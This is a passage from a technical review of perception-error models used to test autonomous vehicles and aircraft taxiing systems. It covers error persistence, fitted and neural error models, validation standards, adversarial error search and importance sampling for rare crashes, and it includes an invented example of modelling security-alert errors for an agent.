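These models all draw the detector's errors afresh at each step. So does *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), which writes the probability of a simulated run as the product of the probabilities of the detector's outputs at each step. Error rates in such a model can depend on the current state, so misses can cluster while a car is far from an obstacle. But a miss doesn't make the next one more likely unless the state includes the detector's earlier outputs or whatever caused them.

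The result about giving up depends heavily on this assumption. The published model allows ten attempts and gives each a 17.9% chance of failing the check, whatever happened before, so the probability of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 30 million. But the system takes its repeated images from nearly the same place in the same light, so a failed image will probably be followed by another. If 90% of failures were followed by another failure, the probability of ten in a row would be 7%.

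The probability of failure in two steps also depends on whether errors persist. Such a failure usually begins when TaxiNet misreads a straight heading as a left one. If that misreading always lasted for a second step, the probability would rise from 1% to about 9%. This is an extreme case, but it leaves the first step's error rates unchanged.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) base a test on real differences between images, splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The researchers built a confusion matrix for each group and calculated the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps. For comparison, they also ran a model that chose the lighting at random at every step, which is equivalent to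 using a single matrix for all images.

| Lighting | Probability of failure in 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

These are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and pointing straight ahead. The random-lighting figure is ten times the figure for a bright taxiway and just over half the figure for a dark one.

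The assumption of independence has little effect on the overall failure rate here, though. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images were dark. If 57% of journeys were dark throughout and the rest were bright throughout, the average probability of failure would be at most about 33%, close to the 30.7% from random lighting. But the assumption hides the fact that nearly all the failures happen in the dark, which would matter a great deal to an airport that used the system only in good light.

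Errors can also cluster by route. Watson and colleagues modelled a small racing car that navigates by lidar, using a separate confusion matrix for each type of track segment. The worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns.

Splitting the data removes only the clustering that someone anticipated. Within the bright images, the model still draws each error independently, so a faded centre line or a long shadow could produce a run of errors that the 3.0% does not include. The researchers warn against taking their failure probabilities too literally, because the models are highly simplified.

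### Bounds for when the error pattern is unknown

Engineers who don't know how conditions will change can calculate a limit on the probability of failure that holds for any sequence. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet by finding a set of starting conditions from which the probability of failure is at most 30.6% in any stretch, bright or dark. They also checked that an aircraft that gets through one stretch satisfies the same conditions at the start of the next. The probability of failure in k stretches is then at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ, whatever order the lighting changes in. This bound is loose and reaches 84% after five stretches.

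Another approach replaces each error rate with a range. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle. The researchers divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. With 50 bins, each interval needs 99.9% confidence to give 95% confidence that all 50 are correct. They then widened the intervals to allow for changes in the detection rate within a bin, since a detector usually performs better closer to the obstacle.

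Cleaveland and colleagues tried this on an artificial detector that saw the obstacle 18% of the time at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 95% at 5 metres. The true safety probability fell within the calculated range for every bin size they tested. Without the extra widening, it did so only when the bins were very small. This experiment could not reveal a problem with persistent errors, because the detector made an independent random choice each time. They also used a real object detector, YOLO11, in a driving simulator and report that their safety estimates were cautious there too. This is better evidence, but it covers only one detector and one braking task.

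Their confidence intervals treat every frame as a separate trial. For the persistent detector described above, where 17 frames provide only as much information as one independent frame, the interval would need to be about four times as wide. Even a wide enough interval covers only uncertainty about the detection rate. A model that allows any rate between 85% and 95% but draws each frame independently still gives almost no chance of ten misses in a row.

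Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, consider a detector that moves to a new environment. Their method calculates a safety guarantee from intervals like these, then uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the detector's error rates still lie within them. The resulting guarantee has two parts, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe at least 95% of the time. In their experiments, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones, so it would probably detect a move from bright taxiways to dark ones. But their model also draws the surroundings afresh at every step, so the method checks for changes in the error rates but not for runs of errors.

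### Adding memory to the model

The simple mathematical fix is to include the detector's previous output in the model's state, along with the position of the car or aircraft, so that the next error can depend on the last one. TaxiNet has 15 combinations of zone and heading and 15 possible readings of them, so the enlarged model would have 225 states plus its failure states. A model checker could easily handle that many, since Badithela and colleagues point out that model checkers have handled Markov chains with billions of states.

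The probabilities this analysis needs are hard to estimate. A confusion matrix counts images without regard to their order, so it can't show how often one error follows another. Engineers need many continuous recordings to measure that. If the 11,108 TaxiNet images were spread evenly over 225 combinations, each combination would have about 49 examples from which to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible next readings. The combinations that matter most, such as a repeated error near the edge of the taxiway, would probably have far fewer.

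## Error models built from recorded detector output

Recordings can show how often one error follows another if someone has established what was really there at each moment. In 2023, Piazzoni and colleagues used such recordings to estimate the parameters of their perception error model (PEM). In their 2020 paper, they had set the parameters of such a model by hand, choosing how often an object was visible and how long on average it stayed visible or hidden.

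### Fitting the model

The data came from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its annotations give the true positions of the surrounding objects twice a second. The researchers replayed the raw camera, lidar and radar data through the perception software of Baidu's Apollo and logged the output. For each annotated moment, they then had one list of true objects and one of perceived objects.

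They then paired the objects on the two lists under their 10-metre limit and counted any unpaired true object as a miss. With a limit this wide, a missed car and a phantom 8 metres away could be recorded as one detected car with an 8-metre position error. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, used a limit of 2 metres on the same recordings, so a car reported 2.1 metres from its true position counted as missed. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, says testers should state their matching rule and how they treat hidden objects and timing.

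Detection depends on where an object is and how much of it is visible. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore divided the area around the car into zones, using 30° sectors and rings 10 metres wide. They also grouped objects by the four visibility levels in the nuScenes annotations, the lowest of which covers objects less than 40% visible. Each combination of zone and visibility level is a partition with its own seven parameters. A grid reaching 100 metres would have 480 partitions and 3,360 parameters.

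Two of the seven parameters describe detection. One is the chance that the software detects an object it detected in the previous frame, and the other is the chance that it detects an object it missed in the previous frame. Together they define a two-state Markov chain, and both can be estimated by counting. Suppose that in one partition the software detected the object in 570 of the 600 frames that followed a detection, and in 30 of the 100 frames that followed a miss. The two chances are then 95% and 30%, and a gap in detection lasts 3.3 frames on average, or about 1.7 seconds at two frames a second.

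The other five parameters describe the position error of a detected object. The model expresses distance error as the ratio of perceived to true distance, and direction error as the difference between the perceived and true angles. It draws both from a normal distribution, which needs two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. With a mean ratio of 1.05, for example, a car 30 metres away would appear 1.5 metres too far away on average.

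Some partitions contain very few recorded objects or none, so the researchers filled them in with a conditional autoregressive model, a method from map analysis. It starts from the assumption that each parameter equals its average across the neighbouring partitions, which are those that share an edge and have the same visibility level. The more data a partition has, the further its estimate can move from that average. An empty partition gets the average itself. This is a sensible way to use sparse data, but it could blur a real boundary, such as the edge of a camera's field of view, if one side has few recordings.

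The same procedure works for any set of sensors, because the researchers can choose which recorded signals to replay. They fitted one model to the camera alone, one to the lidar alone and one to the camera, lidar and radar together. For objects straight ahead, the camera's detection rate fell most slowly with distance, but its position errors were large. Beyond 30 metres, the combined sensors had a higher detection rate than the lidar alone.

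With annotations half a second apart, the model also can't reproduce a flicker that begins and ends between two of them. A tester who runs the model at a different rate must convert its probabilities. If a miss follows a miss 90% of the time at half-second steps, the average gap in detection is five seconds. Using the same 90% at ten steps a second would shorten it to one second.

### What the fitted model leaves out

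In a simulation, the fitted model goes through the real objects one at a time. For each one, it draws whether the software detects it and, if so, a position error. The results make up the perceived list. Each real object produces at most one report and nothing else can produce one, so the model never generates duplicates or false alarms.

This limit comes from the fitted model, since the general PEM definition allows the perceived list to be longer than the true one. None of the model's seven parameters covers perceived objects that the matching step left unpaired, so the fitting discards the recorded phantoms and duplicates that a tester would need.

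The model also treats position errors as independent from one frame to the next, apart from the partition's average error. Real software may place a car 2 metres too far to the left for several seconds. The model would more likely scatter the reported positions around the true one. A tracker can average out that scatter but not a steady offset. Piazzoni and colleagues mention earlier models, fitted to private data, that link such errors over time.

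The model also generates each object's errors independently, apart from the effects of zone and visibility. If low sun hides three cyclists at once, the fitted model will reproduce each cyclist's miss rate but will rarely miss all three together.

Later work has kept some of these restrictions. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adopts the PEM idea and concentrates on random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias, on the grounds that these errors are common in practice.

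### From random noise to a model of the whole scene

*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared five error models of increasing detail. Each was meant to imitate PnPNet, a neural network that detects objects from lidar data and forecasts their movement over the next three seconds. Most of the researchers worked at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which operated the car in the Tempe collision.

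The simplest model, NoNoise, passes on the true objects unchanged. GaussianNoise adds random errors of a fixed size to the position, dimensions and heading of each object, and deletes objects at random at the detector's measured miss rate. MultimodalNoise deletes objects in the same way but draws the other errors from a mixture of eight normal distributions fitted to the recorded errors. A mixture suits forecasts because a car at a junction may turn or go straight, so the errors fall into separate groups.

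ActorNoise is a small neural network that predicts the errors for each object from its shape and movement. It can learn, for example, that forecasts are usually better for parked cars than for cars that move irregularly. But like the simpler models, it can only alter or delete objects that exist.

ContextNoise is a larger network that takes as input a set of overhead images showing the objects, the map and the areas hidden from the car. It predicts a bounding box and a confidence score at every point of the image grid, so it can put a box where there is no object or give a real object the wrong label. In one example, both PnPNet and ContextNoise misclassified a group of partly hidden pedestrians as a parked vehicle.

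Neighbouring points often produce boxes for the same object, so ContextNoise ends with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and removes others that overlap it heavily. For cars, the overlap threshold is 0.5, where the area two boxes share is half the total area they cover. This removes most duplicates, but two boxes for one car would both remain if they were far enough apart.

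The researchers trained the detector and the error models on separate recordings. A detector usually makes fewer errors on scenes it was trained on, so an error model fitted to those scenes would produce too few errors.

They then used average precision to measure how well each model reproduced the detector's output, treating the detector's boxes as the right answers. Average precision combines the share of simulated boxes that match a detector box with the share of detector boxes that the simulation reproduces. A perfect imitation would score 100.

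| Model | Average precision, nuScenes cars | Average precision, vehicles in Uber's data | Share of detector's boxes matched, nuScenes cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaussianNoise | 4.9 | 16.5 | 13.0% |
| MultimodalNoise | 12.8 | 30.7 | 21.1% |
| NoNoise | 51.5 | 71.7 | 72.0% |
| ActorNoise | 65.7 | 86.6 | 72.1% |
| ContextNoise | 72.2 | 91.8 | 80.3% |

The last column shows roughly what a model misses by working only on real objects. NoNoise outputs every labelled car, yet 28% of the detector's boxes matched none of them. Those must have been phantoms, duplicates, badly placed boxes or boxes around unlabelled cars. ActorNoise hardly reduced this figure, and ContextNoise, the best model, still failed to reproduce about 20% of the detector's boxes.

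Both simple noise models did worse than no noise, which Wong and colleagues take as evidence that an error model needs information about the scene. But their measure puts random models at a disadvantage. Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects. A model that misses none agrees with the detector on 90% of the objects. A model that misses a random 10% has the right miss rate but agrees on only about 82%, because it usually deletes the wrong objects. Similarly, if the detector's position errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the true position is typically 1 metre from the reported one, while a position simulated by adding independent noise of the same size to the true one is typically 1.4 metres from the reported one.

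The low scores therefore show that random noise doesn't predict which errors the detector will make in a given frame, though its error rates may still be right. The success of ActorNoise and ContextNoise is more informative, because they could only have beaten NoNoise if many of the detector's errors were predictable from the scene.

In the *Supplementary Materials* to the same paper, Wong, Zhang and colleagues also trained ContextNoise on smaller samples. With 125 recorded scenarios instead of 2,500, it still imitated vehicle detections much better than NoNoise did. But its forecasts for cyclists were on average 126 centimetres from the detector's, compared with 49 for NoNoise, and it needed all 2,500 scenarios to do as well.

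The researchers then tried the trained network on 500 recordings of tests staged at a track, and it again did better than NoNoise overall. However, these recordings had labels only for objects that might interact with the car. The comparison left out detector boxes that didn't overlap a labeled object, so it couldn't check phantoms in empty parts of the road.

### A model that can draw different errors for the same scene

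ContextNoise always gives the same output for the same input. A real detector might miss a distant cyclist in one image and detect the same cyclist in an almost identical one, so a tester may want several plausible outputs for one scene. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) presents a generative model for this purpose, which turns random numbers into a set of errors that suits the scene.

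EMPERROR starts with a list of candidate detections. Some begin as copies of the true objects, and another 128 match no real object, so they can become false alarms. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then adjusts each candidate based on the others and the map. This lets EMPERROR reproduce cases where one car hides another, a row of parked cars shares the same error in heading, or two candidates end up on the same car. Camera-based detectors often place such duplicates at different depths along the same line of sight, because a single image gives little information about distance.

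During training, one part of the EMPERROR network compresses the errors in the real detector's output into a short list of numbers for each candidate. Another part learns to rebuild the output from these numbers and the true scene. A third part learns which numbers are likely given only the true scene. After training, EMPERROR needs no sensor data because it draws the numbers from what the third part has learned.

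Hanselmann and colleagues fitted the model to three camera-based detectors, using nuScenes recordings that the detectors had not been trained on. To compare the model with a detector, they plotted the precision of each against its recall, the share of real objects it finds, and measured the area between the two curves. Random models are not at a disadvantage here, as they were in the other comparison, because a model doesn't have to make the same mistake as the detector in the same frame.

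| Detector | Precision gap, best simpler model | Precision gap, EMPERROR |
|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| BEVFormer | 0.068 | 0.046 |
| StreamPETR | 0.066 | 0.056 |

The simpler models in the table predict errors for each object separately and produce no phantoms. For DETR3D, the researchers also tried random noise with a single fixed distribution. Its gap was 0.082, so it matched the detector poorly on this fairer measure too.

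EMPERROR reproduced position and speed errors better than the simpler models, but it was about equal or slightly worse for heading errors. Removing the 128 extra candidates increased the precision gap for DETR3D from 0.038 to 0.051, almost as large as the best simpler model's gap. Most of the gain in precision therefore seems to have come from modelling false alarms. Doubling the number of extra candidates made no difference to the gap.

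The models differ in the errors they can produce and in whether one frame affects the next.

| Model | Misses | Wrong label | Phantoms | Duplicates | Link between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEM fitted to nuScenes | Yes | No | No | No | For misses only |
| GaussianNoise, MultimodalNoise | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| ActorNoise | Yes | No | No | No | Only through similar inputs |
| ContextNoise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly removed | Only through similar inputs |
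| EMPERROR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described |

The two neural networks that can produce phantoms have no explicit rule for how long a phantom lasts. ContextNoise may repeat a phantom while the scene stays nearly the same. EMPERROR draws new random numbers for each scene, so a phantom could vanish in the next frame and return in the one after. The much simpler PEM is the only model in the table fitted to how long errors last, but it does not produce phantoms.

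### What a realistic false alarm requires

Phantoms in real detector output can last a long time. Kaul and colleagues found one about 20 metres ahead of the car that lasted 39 frames, or about 19 seconds. It may have continued after the recording ended, since nuScenes scenes are only 20 seconds long. In another scene, one phantom lasted 24 frames and two others lasted only three each.

To add false alarms to a PEM, an engineer first needs their rate, which varies widely between systems. On nuScenes, Kaul and colleagues counted 40,172 separate phantom cars from CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector, and 3,440 from BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras. The rate also depends on the confidence score above which a detection counts. Kaul and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1 for every system, although that score may not mean the same thing in each.

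The engineer also needs to know where false alarms appear. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) credits Muckenhuber and colleagues with a model that adds false detections to an object list with probabilities taken from real sensor data. These probabilities would be more useful if they varied by location, because a false detection in the car's lane can make it brake, while one behind a fence probably won't.

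How long a phantom detection lasts matters as much as how often phantoms occur. Kaul and colleagues estimated the speed a car would lose to each phantom by multiplying the phantom's duration by the average braking needed to avoid it. The 24-frame phantom required gentle braking of 1.46 m/s², but over 12 seconds the car would lose 17.5 m/s. A three-frame phantom required 6.4 m/s², for a loss of only 9.5 m/s. For the same reason, the lidar-based system AB3DMOT had a higher total than CenterPoint on nuScenes cars, 60,242 against 39,955 m/s, although it produced about 4,000 fewer phantoms. These totals are calculated, not measured in driving, and they include many phantoms outside the car's path.

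The injection experiment by Nascimento and colleagues had no lifetimes of this kind. Even at the highest error probability, its intermittent phantoms lasted only about 0.03 seconds on average, while its permanent ones lasted for the whole run. An engineer could instead draw each lifetime from the recorded ones, treating any cut off by the end of a recording as minimum values. Recorded lifetimes can also be too short because a tracker may lose a phantom and then report it under a new identity, in which case Kaul and colleagues count it twice.

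Duplicates need a separate rule that specifies how often one object or phantom produces a second report, how far apart the two reports are, and whether they begin and end together. Drawing the second report independently would give the agent two errors that seldom coincide, while always copying the first report exactly would make the duplicate too easy for the agent to spot.

Several false alarms may have the same cause. Radar signals can bounce off a wall or another car and create a ghost of a real object in the wrong place. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) reports that ghosts accounted for 40 to 60% of the false alarms in its experiments. A ghost depends on both the real object and the reflecting surface, so it should move when the object moves and disappear when the object leaves. An error model that samples ghosts independently of the real objects would produce the right number of ghosts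 but lose this connection. To preserve it, the model should first sample the cause, such as a reflecting wall, and then all the errors it produces.

### An error model for an alert monitor

The same approach could work for a monitor that sends security alerts to a language-model agent. All numbers in the following example are invented.

A company logs every alert from its monitor for 60 days, including the time, rule, machine and exact text. Investigators later decide whether each alert was right. Of the 1,200 alerts, 60 belong to six intrusions and 1,140 are false. The investigators then group the false alerts into episodes, each with a single cause.

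| Cause | Episodes | Alerts per episode | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | 60 | 12 | 720 |
| Company-wide software update | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| A user's mistake | 30 | 4 | 120 |

The investigators' verdicts take the place of the nuScenes annotations. These verdicts must not rely on the monitor. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) sets a similar requirement for sensor models, that the true positions of objects must not come from the sensor under test. One research group met it by filming traffic from drones to check a lidar system. Investigators in a security team might check the backup schedule or examine the machine. They should also review a random sample of the alerts that the agent dismissed, because otherwise the agent's mistakes would enter the data as correct verdicts.

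An alert log doesn't record the intrusions that the detector missed. To estimate how many there were, the company has to learn of intrusions another way, for example by hiring people to stage attacks and counting how many trigger no alert.

Most days in the log had 12 false alerts from backups and perhaps a few from a user's mistake, while each of the five update days had at least 72. The simplest way to create a test day is to draw false alerts at random from the log, but this would produce an average of 19 a day and very rarely more than 35, which matches no recorded day. Such test days would not reveal that an agent that investigates 19 unrelated alerts carefully might run out of time or context on an update day and start dismissing alerts without checking them.

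The tester should therefore resample whole episodes. To build a test day, the tester puts a recorded backup episode at its usual hour, adds an update episode with a one-in-twelve chance, and adds users' mistakes at their recorded rate. Within each episode, the tester keeps the order of the alerts, the gaps between them and any duplicates. If the tester changes dates or machine names, they must make the same change in the alerts and in the logs that the agent can search. Otherwise the agent may find a contradiction that the real monitor would never have produced.

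Counting episodes also shows more accurately how much the company knows. The 300 update alerts come from only five updates. With five updates in 60 days, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 2 to 12, so the tester should run the agent with several update rates in that range.

Zones around a car have an obvious order, so a tester can fill an empty zone with data from its neighbours. Detection rules have no such order, so a tester would have to judge which ones to group, perhaps those that use the same logs or detect the same kind of attack. Resampling also can't produce an episode that never occurred in the 60 days. A generative model could generate new ones, but somebody would have to check that they are realistic.

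### Two standards of validation

An error model is useful only if its errors are close enough to the real detector's. The usual check is whether the modelled errors have the same size and distribution as the real ones. Piazzoni and colleagues consider this easier and arguably less effective than their stricter standard, which requires the agent to behave with the error model as it would with the real detector.

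Comparing error statistics can reveal differences only in the statistics that someone chose to compare. A tester who compared only miss rates would accept a model with independent misses for a detector whose misses persist. Comparing the agent's behaviour would expose the difference even if nobody had thought to measure runs of consecutive misses. It would also disregard errors that do not affect the agent, such as a slightly wrong size for a distant parked car.

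The stricter standard is hard to meet for a car. If the error model comes from real recordings, the full comparison requires driving a physical car, and any difference between the drive and the simulation might come from the simulator's model of how the car moves rather than from the error model. According to Piazzoni and colleagues, another group avoided this problem by fitting its error model to simulated sensor data, so both versions could run in the same simulator. But this shows only that the error model matches the simulated sensors.

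Wong et al. and Hanselmann et al. gave a planner the real detector's output for a recorded moment, then the modelled output for the same moment, and compared the two plans for the next three seconds. With ContextNoise, the planned positions after three seconds differed by an average of 5.6 centimetres for one planner and 17.6 centimetres for another. An error model that closely matches the real detector when tested with one agent may therefore match it less closely with another.

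How behaviour is measured also matters. The planner that Hanselmann and colleagues tested produced a plan with a collision in 3.40% of scenes when it used the real DETR3D detector and in 3.56% when it used EMPERROR's most likely output. The rates are close, but the collisions could be in different scenes. Wong and colleagues checked this for their own model. Of the scenes in which a planner collided when given either real or modelled detections, it collided in both cases in 65%. Both comparisons assessed plans that the car never carried out, so they could not show whether the match would last through a 19-second phantom.

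The stricter standard is much easier to apply to the alert monitor, because the agent is a program that the company can rerun on recorded alerts. The tester would set aside some recorded days before building the error model, run the agent on those days and on artificial ones, and compare how many alerts it dismisses and how many searches it makes for each cause between the two sets. Since a language model can act differently each time, the tester should run the agent twice on the same recorded days to measure ordinary variation. If it dismisses 95% and 97% of the backup alerts in those two runs but only 80% on the artificial days, something about the artificial alerts is wrong, perhaps a changed date that no longer fits the backup schedule.

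## Simulation experiments with driving software

Error models are meant to show how driving software acts on faulty information. Piazzoni and colleagues ran closed-loop tests by connecting their fitted models to Apollo 5.0, which drove a car in the SVL simulator. The simulator sent the list of real objects to a small server, which applied the error model and sent the perceived objects to Apollo.

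### Three sensor setups on a straight road

The researchers compared the camera alone, the lidar alone, and the camera, lidar and radar together. In the pedestrian scenario, someone steps into the road after 400 metres, timed so that the car will hit them unless it reacts. In the slow-vehicle scenario, the car approaches a vehicle travelling ahead at 7 m/s (25 km/h), which it can follow or overtake. The combined scenario has both, and the slow vehicle may hide the pedestrian.

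The researchers ran each setup 500 times in each scenario. They also ran each scenario 250 times with error-free perception. The table shows how often the car came within 1 metre of the obstacle, which they consider as serious as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle and pedestrian | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

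The lidar results show that Apollo could handle all three scenarios with an imperfect object list. Only the error model differed between the columns, so the camera's errors must have caused the failures. However, zero failures in 500 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.7%.

Detection rates alone would not have predicted the pedestrian result, because the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two models did. Piazzoni and colleagues traced the failures to the camera model's large position errors, which kept Apollo from recognising that a collision was coming. For example, a 3° error in the perceived direction of a pedestrian 40 metres away would shift the pedestrian's apparent position by about 2 metres, which could make someone standing in the lane appear to be on the pavement.

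The 99.2% may not carry over to a real camera, because the fitted model scatters the pedestrian's position from frame to frame instead of holding a steady offset. Either error could cause a collision, but probably not equally often, since scatter distorts the estimate of walking speed while a steady offset shifts the whole path. A tester could measure the difference by rerunning the scenario with errors of the same size, each held for a second or two.

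In the slow-vehicle scenario, some of the close approaches may have been tight overtaking manoeuvres, since the measure doesn't distinguish a near pass from a crash.

Piazzoni and colleagues say the combined scenario was safer because two obstacles made Apollo drive more slowly. This is convincing when the comparison is with the pedestrian alone, where nearly every run failed. But with 500 runs in each set, the difference between 61.6% and 59.0% could easily be chance, so the results don't show that adding a pedestrian made following a slow vehicle safer. They do suggest that the same camera errors can be disastrous at one speed and often harmless at a lower one.

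### Simulated and real perception compared

Wong and colleagues ran two planners, which choose the car's path, on both real and simulated detections. One, called PLT, had learned from 12,000 recordings of smooth human driving. The other was an adaptive cruise control that follows the car ahead.

The researchers report the share of real-perception collisions that an error model reproduced, and the overlap between the collisions with real perception and those with the error model. These two figures give the approximate number of false collisions, which occurred only with the error model. The table gives this number for PLT, per 100 scenes in which PLT collided using PnPNet's real output.

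| Error model | Real collisions reproduced | False collisions added |
|---|---|---|
| NoNoise (perfect perception) | 58 | 10 |
| GaussianNoise | 93 | 169 |
| MultimodalNoise | 94 | 271 |
| ActorNoise | 64 | 10 |
| ContextNoise | 74 | 14 |

Testing with perfect perception would have missed 42 of the 100 collisions. The two random-noise models missed very few, but they added far more false collisions than there were real collisions. An engineer reviewing the results from the noise models would spend most of the time on failures that the real detector doesn't cause.

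ContextNoise produced 88 collisions in total, fairly close to 100, so it would be a reasonable tool for estimating this planner's overall collision rate. It is less reliable for finding the particular scenes that need fixing, since it missed 26 of them.

PLT also collided in 58 of the 100 scenes when it had perfect detections and perfect forecasts of everyone's movement, so better perception alone would not have prevented those collisions.

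For the cruise control, ContextNoise again reproduced 74 of 100 collisions and added about 21. The published figures for perfect perception can't both be right. The overlap is given as 52.9% and the share of collisions reproduced as 32.4%, but the overlap can't exceed that share.

A realistic error model can reveal planning behavior that tests with perfect predictions miss. In one scene, PnPNet predicted the wrong path for another vehicle, and PLT responded by planning a lane change. PLT again planned to change lanes when ContextNoise reproduced the wrong prediction, but it stayed in its lane when given perfect predictions.

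### Searching for errors that cause a collision

Most simulated errors do no harm, so a tester looking for weaknesses may prefer to search for the harmful ones. Hanselmann and colleagues did this with their generative model, EMPERROR, while keeping the errors plausible. The planner they tested was a neural network trained to imitate human drivers.

EMPERROR turns a short list of numbers for each candidate detection into a set of errors, so the search looks for numbers that lead to a collision:

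1. Start with the most likely numbers for the scene.
2. Give the resulting detections to the planner and measure how close its three-second plan comes to any real object.
3. Adjust the numbers slightly to bring the plan closer, with a penalty for unlikely values.
4. If a number has moved too far from its average, return it to the limit, which is one, two or three standard deviations.
5. Repeat until the plan hits something or the search has taken 100 steps.

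The search tries up to five times per scene, each time leaving out the object it targeted before. It is efficient because EMPERROR and the planner are both neural networks, so a program can calculate how a small change in each number would move the planned path. This requires access to the planner's internal calculations, which an outside tester may not have.

The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

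| Detector | Real output | Most likely errors | Search within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

With the widest limit, the search raised the collision rate by 65 to 85% compared with the most likely errors, which means between two and three more scenes per hundred ended in a collision. The search found no collision in about 94% of scenes, but a search that follows small improvements can get stuck and miss one.

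The errors found by the search mostly changed the car's speed, for example by making it brake suddenly or accelerate while the surrounding traffic was standing still. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner had learned a bias toward driving straight ahead, which is what cars do in most recordings.

The errors in the successful attacks were no larger, in median or spread, than DETR3D's own errors, which supports the claim that each error is plausible. But an error found by search differs from a typical one in how its parts combine, and the combination can be extremely unlikely even if every part is ordinary. Suppose a collision requires eight independent numbers each to be at least two standard deviations from their average in a particular direction. Each number would be that far out about once in 44 draws, but all eight would be at once only about once in 14 trillion draws.

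The 5.88% in the table is the share of scenes in which the search found a harmful combination of errors within the limits, not an estimate of how often the planner would collide. The natural estimate of ordinary performance would come from errors drawn at random from EMPERROR, but the table has no column for these. A tester could add one by drawing a thousand sets of errors for every scene and counting the collisions.

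These searches changed the errors but not the recorded traffic. In *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Turlej (2023) generates the movements of the surrounding vehicles together with the perception errors. This could reveal that a planner can handle a late detection or a car cutting in, but not both at once. It also makes the likelihood of a failure harder to judge, because the tester must also know how often the traffic situation occurs.

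### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Random draws give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but they become impractical when failures are rare. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 1% would take ten billion runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a rare crash rate by making errors more frequent in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, independently each time, and the car crashes if the detector misses it in all five frames of an approach. The car then crashes in one approach out of 100,000. If the tester raises the miss rate to 50%, it crashes in one run out of 32. Five misses in a row are (0.1/0.5)⁵, or 0.00032, times as likely at the true miss rate as in the altered simulation, so the tester counts each crash as 0.00032 of a crash. Multiplying one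 in 32 by 0.00032 gives the true crash rate of one in 100,000.

Choosing which errors to make more frequent is difficult. If the altered simulation produces crashes that would hardly ever happen in that form, their weights are almost zero and the estimate is likely to be far too low. Innes and Ramamoorthy address this in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* with a simulation that learns where errors matter. They tested an automatic braking system in the CARLA simulator. The car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the car in front brakes abruptly. In each frame, an error model determines whether the camera-based detector registers the car in front.

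The procedure starts with miss rates close to the detector's own. After each batch of 100 runs, it selects the few in which the cars came closest, even if none of them crashed. It then adjusts the miss rates to make such runs more common, giving more weight to runs that would be likely with the real detector. After ten batches, it does 100 final runs and uses them to calculate the crash probability. The adjusted miss rates depend only on the distance between the cars, so the procedure can learn to make the detector miss the car in front at distances where a miss is dangerous and detect it at other distances.

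Weighting the selected runs can stall the learning. A run's likelihood is a product of about 100 probabilities, so one run can outweigh all the others by many orders of magnitude. Innes and Ramamoorthy reduce the differences by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 during learning, but not in the final estimate, where doing so would give a wrong answer.

For comparison, they also used ordinary sampling and a simple alternative labelled "NAIVE-50", which presumably gave every frame a 50% chance of a miss.

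| Method | Runs used for the estimate | Runs with a crash | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| NAIVE-50 | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| NAIVE-50 | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

NAIVE-50 produced many crashes, but they were extremely improbable. Its estimate grew about 18,000-fold when the number of runs rose from 100 to 1,000, so it had clearly not converged. At 100 runs, the standard error was only 18% of the estimate, too small to indicate the problem. The adaptive method has a standard error of about 76%, so its result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. But NAIVE-50's estimate is lower than that result by a factor of about 10²⁹.

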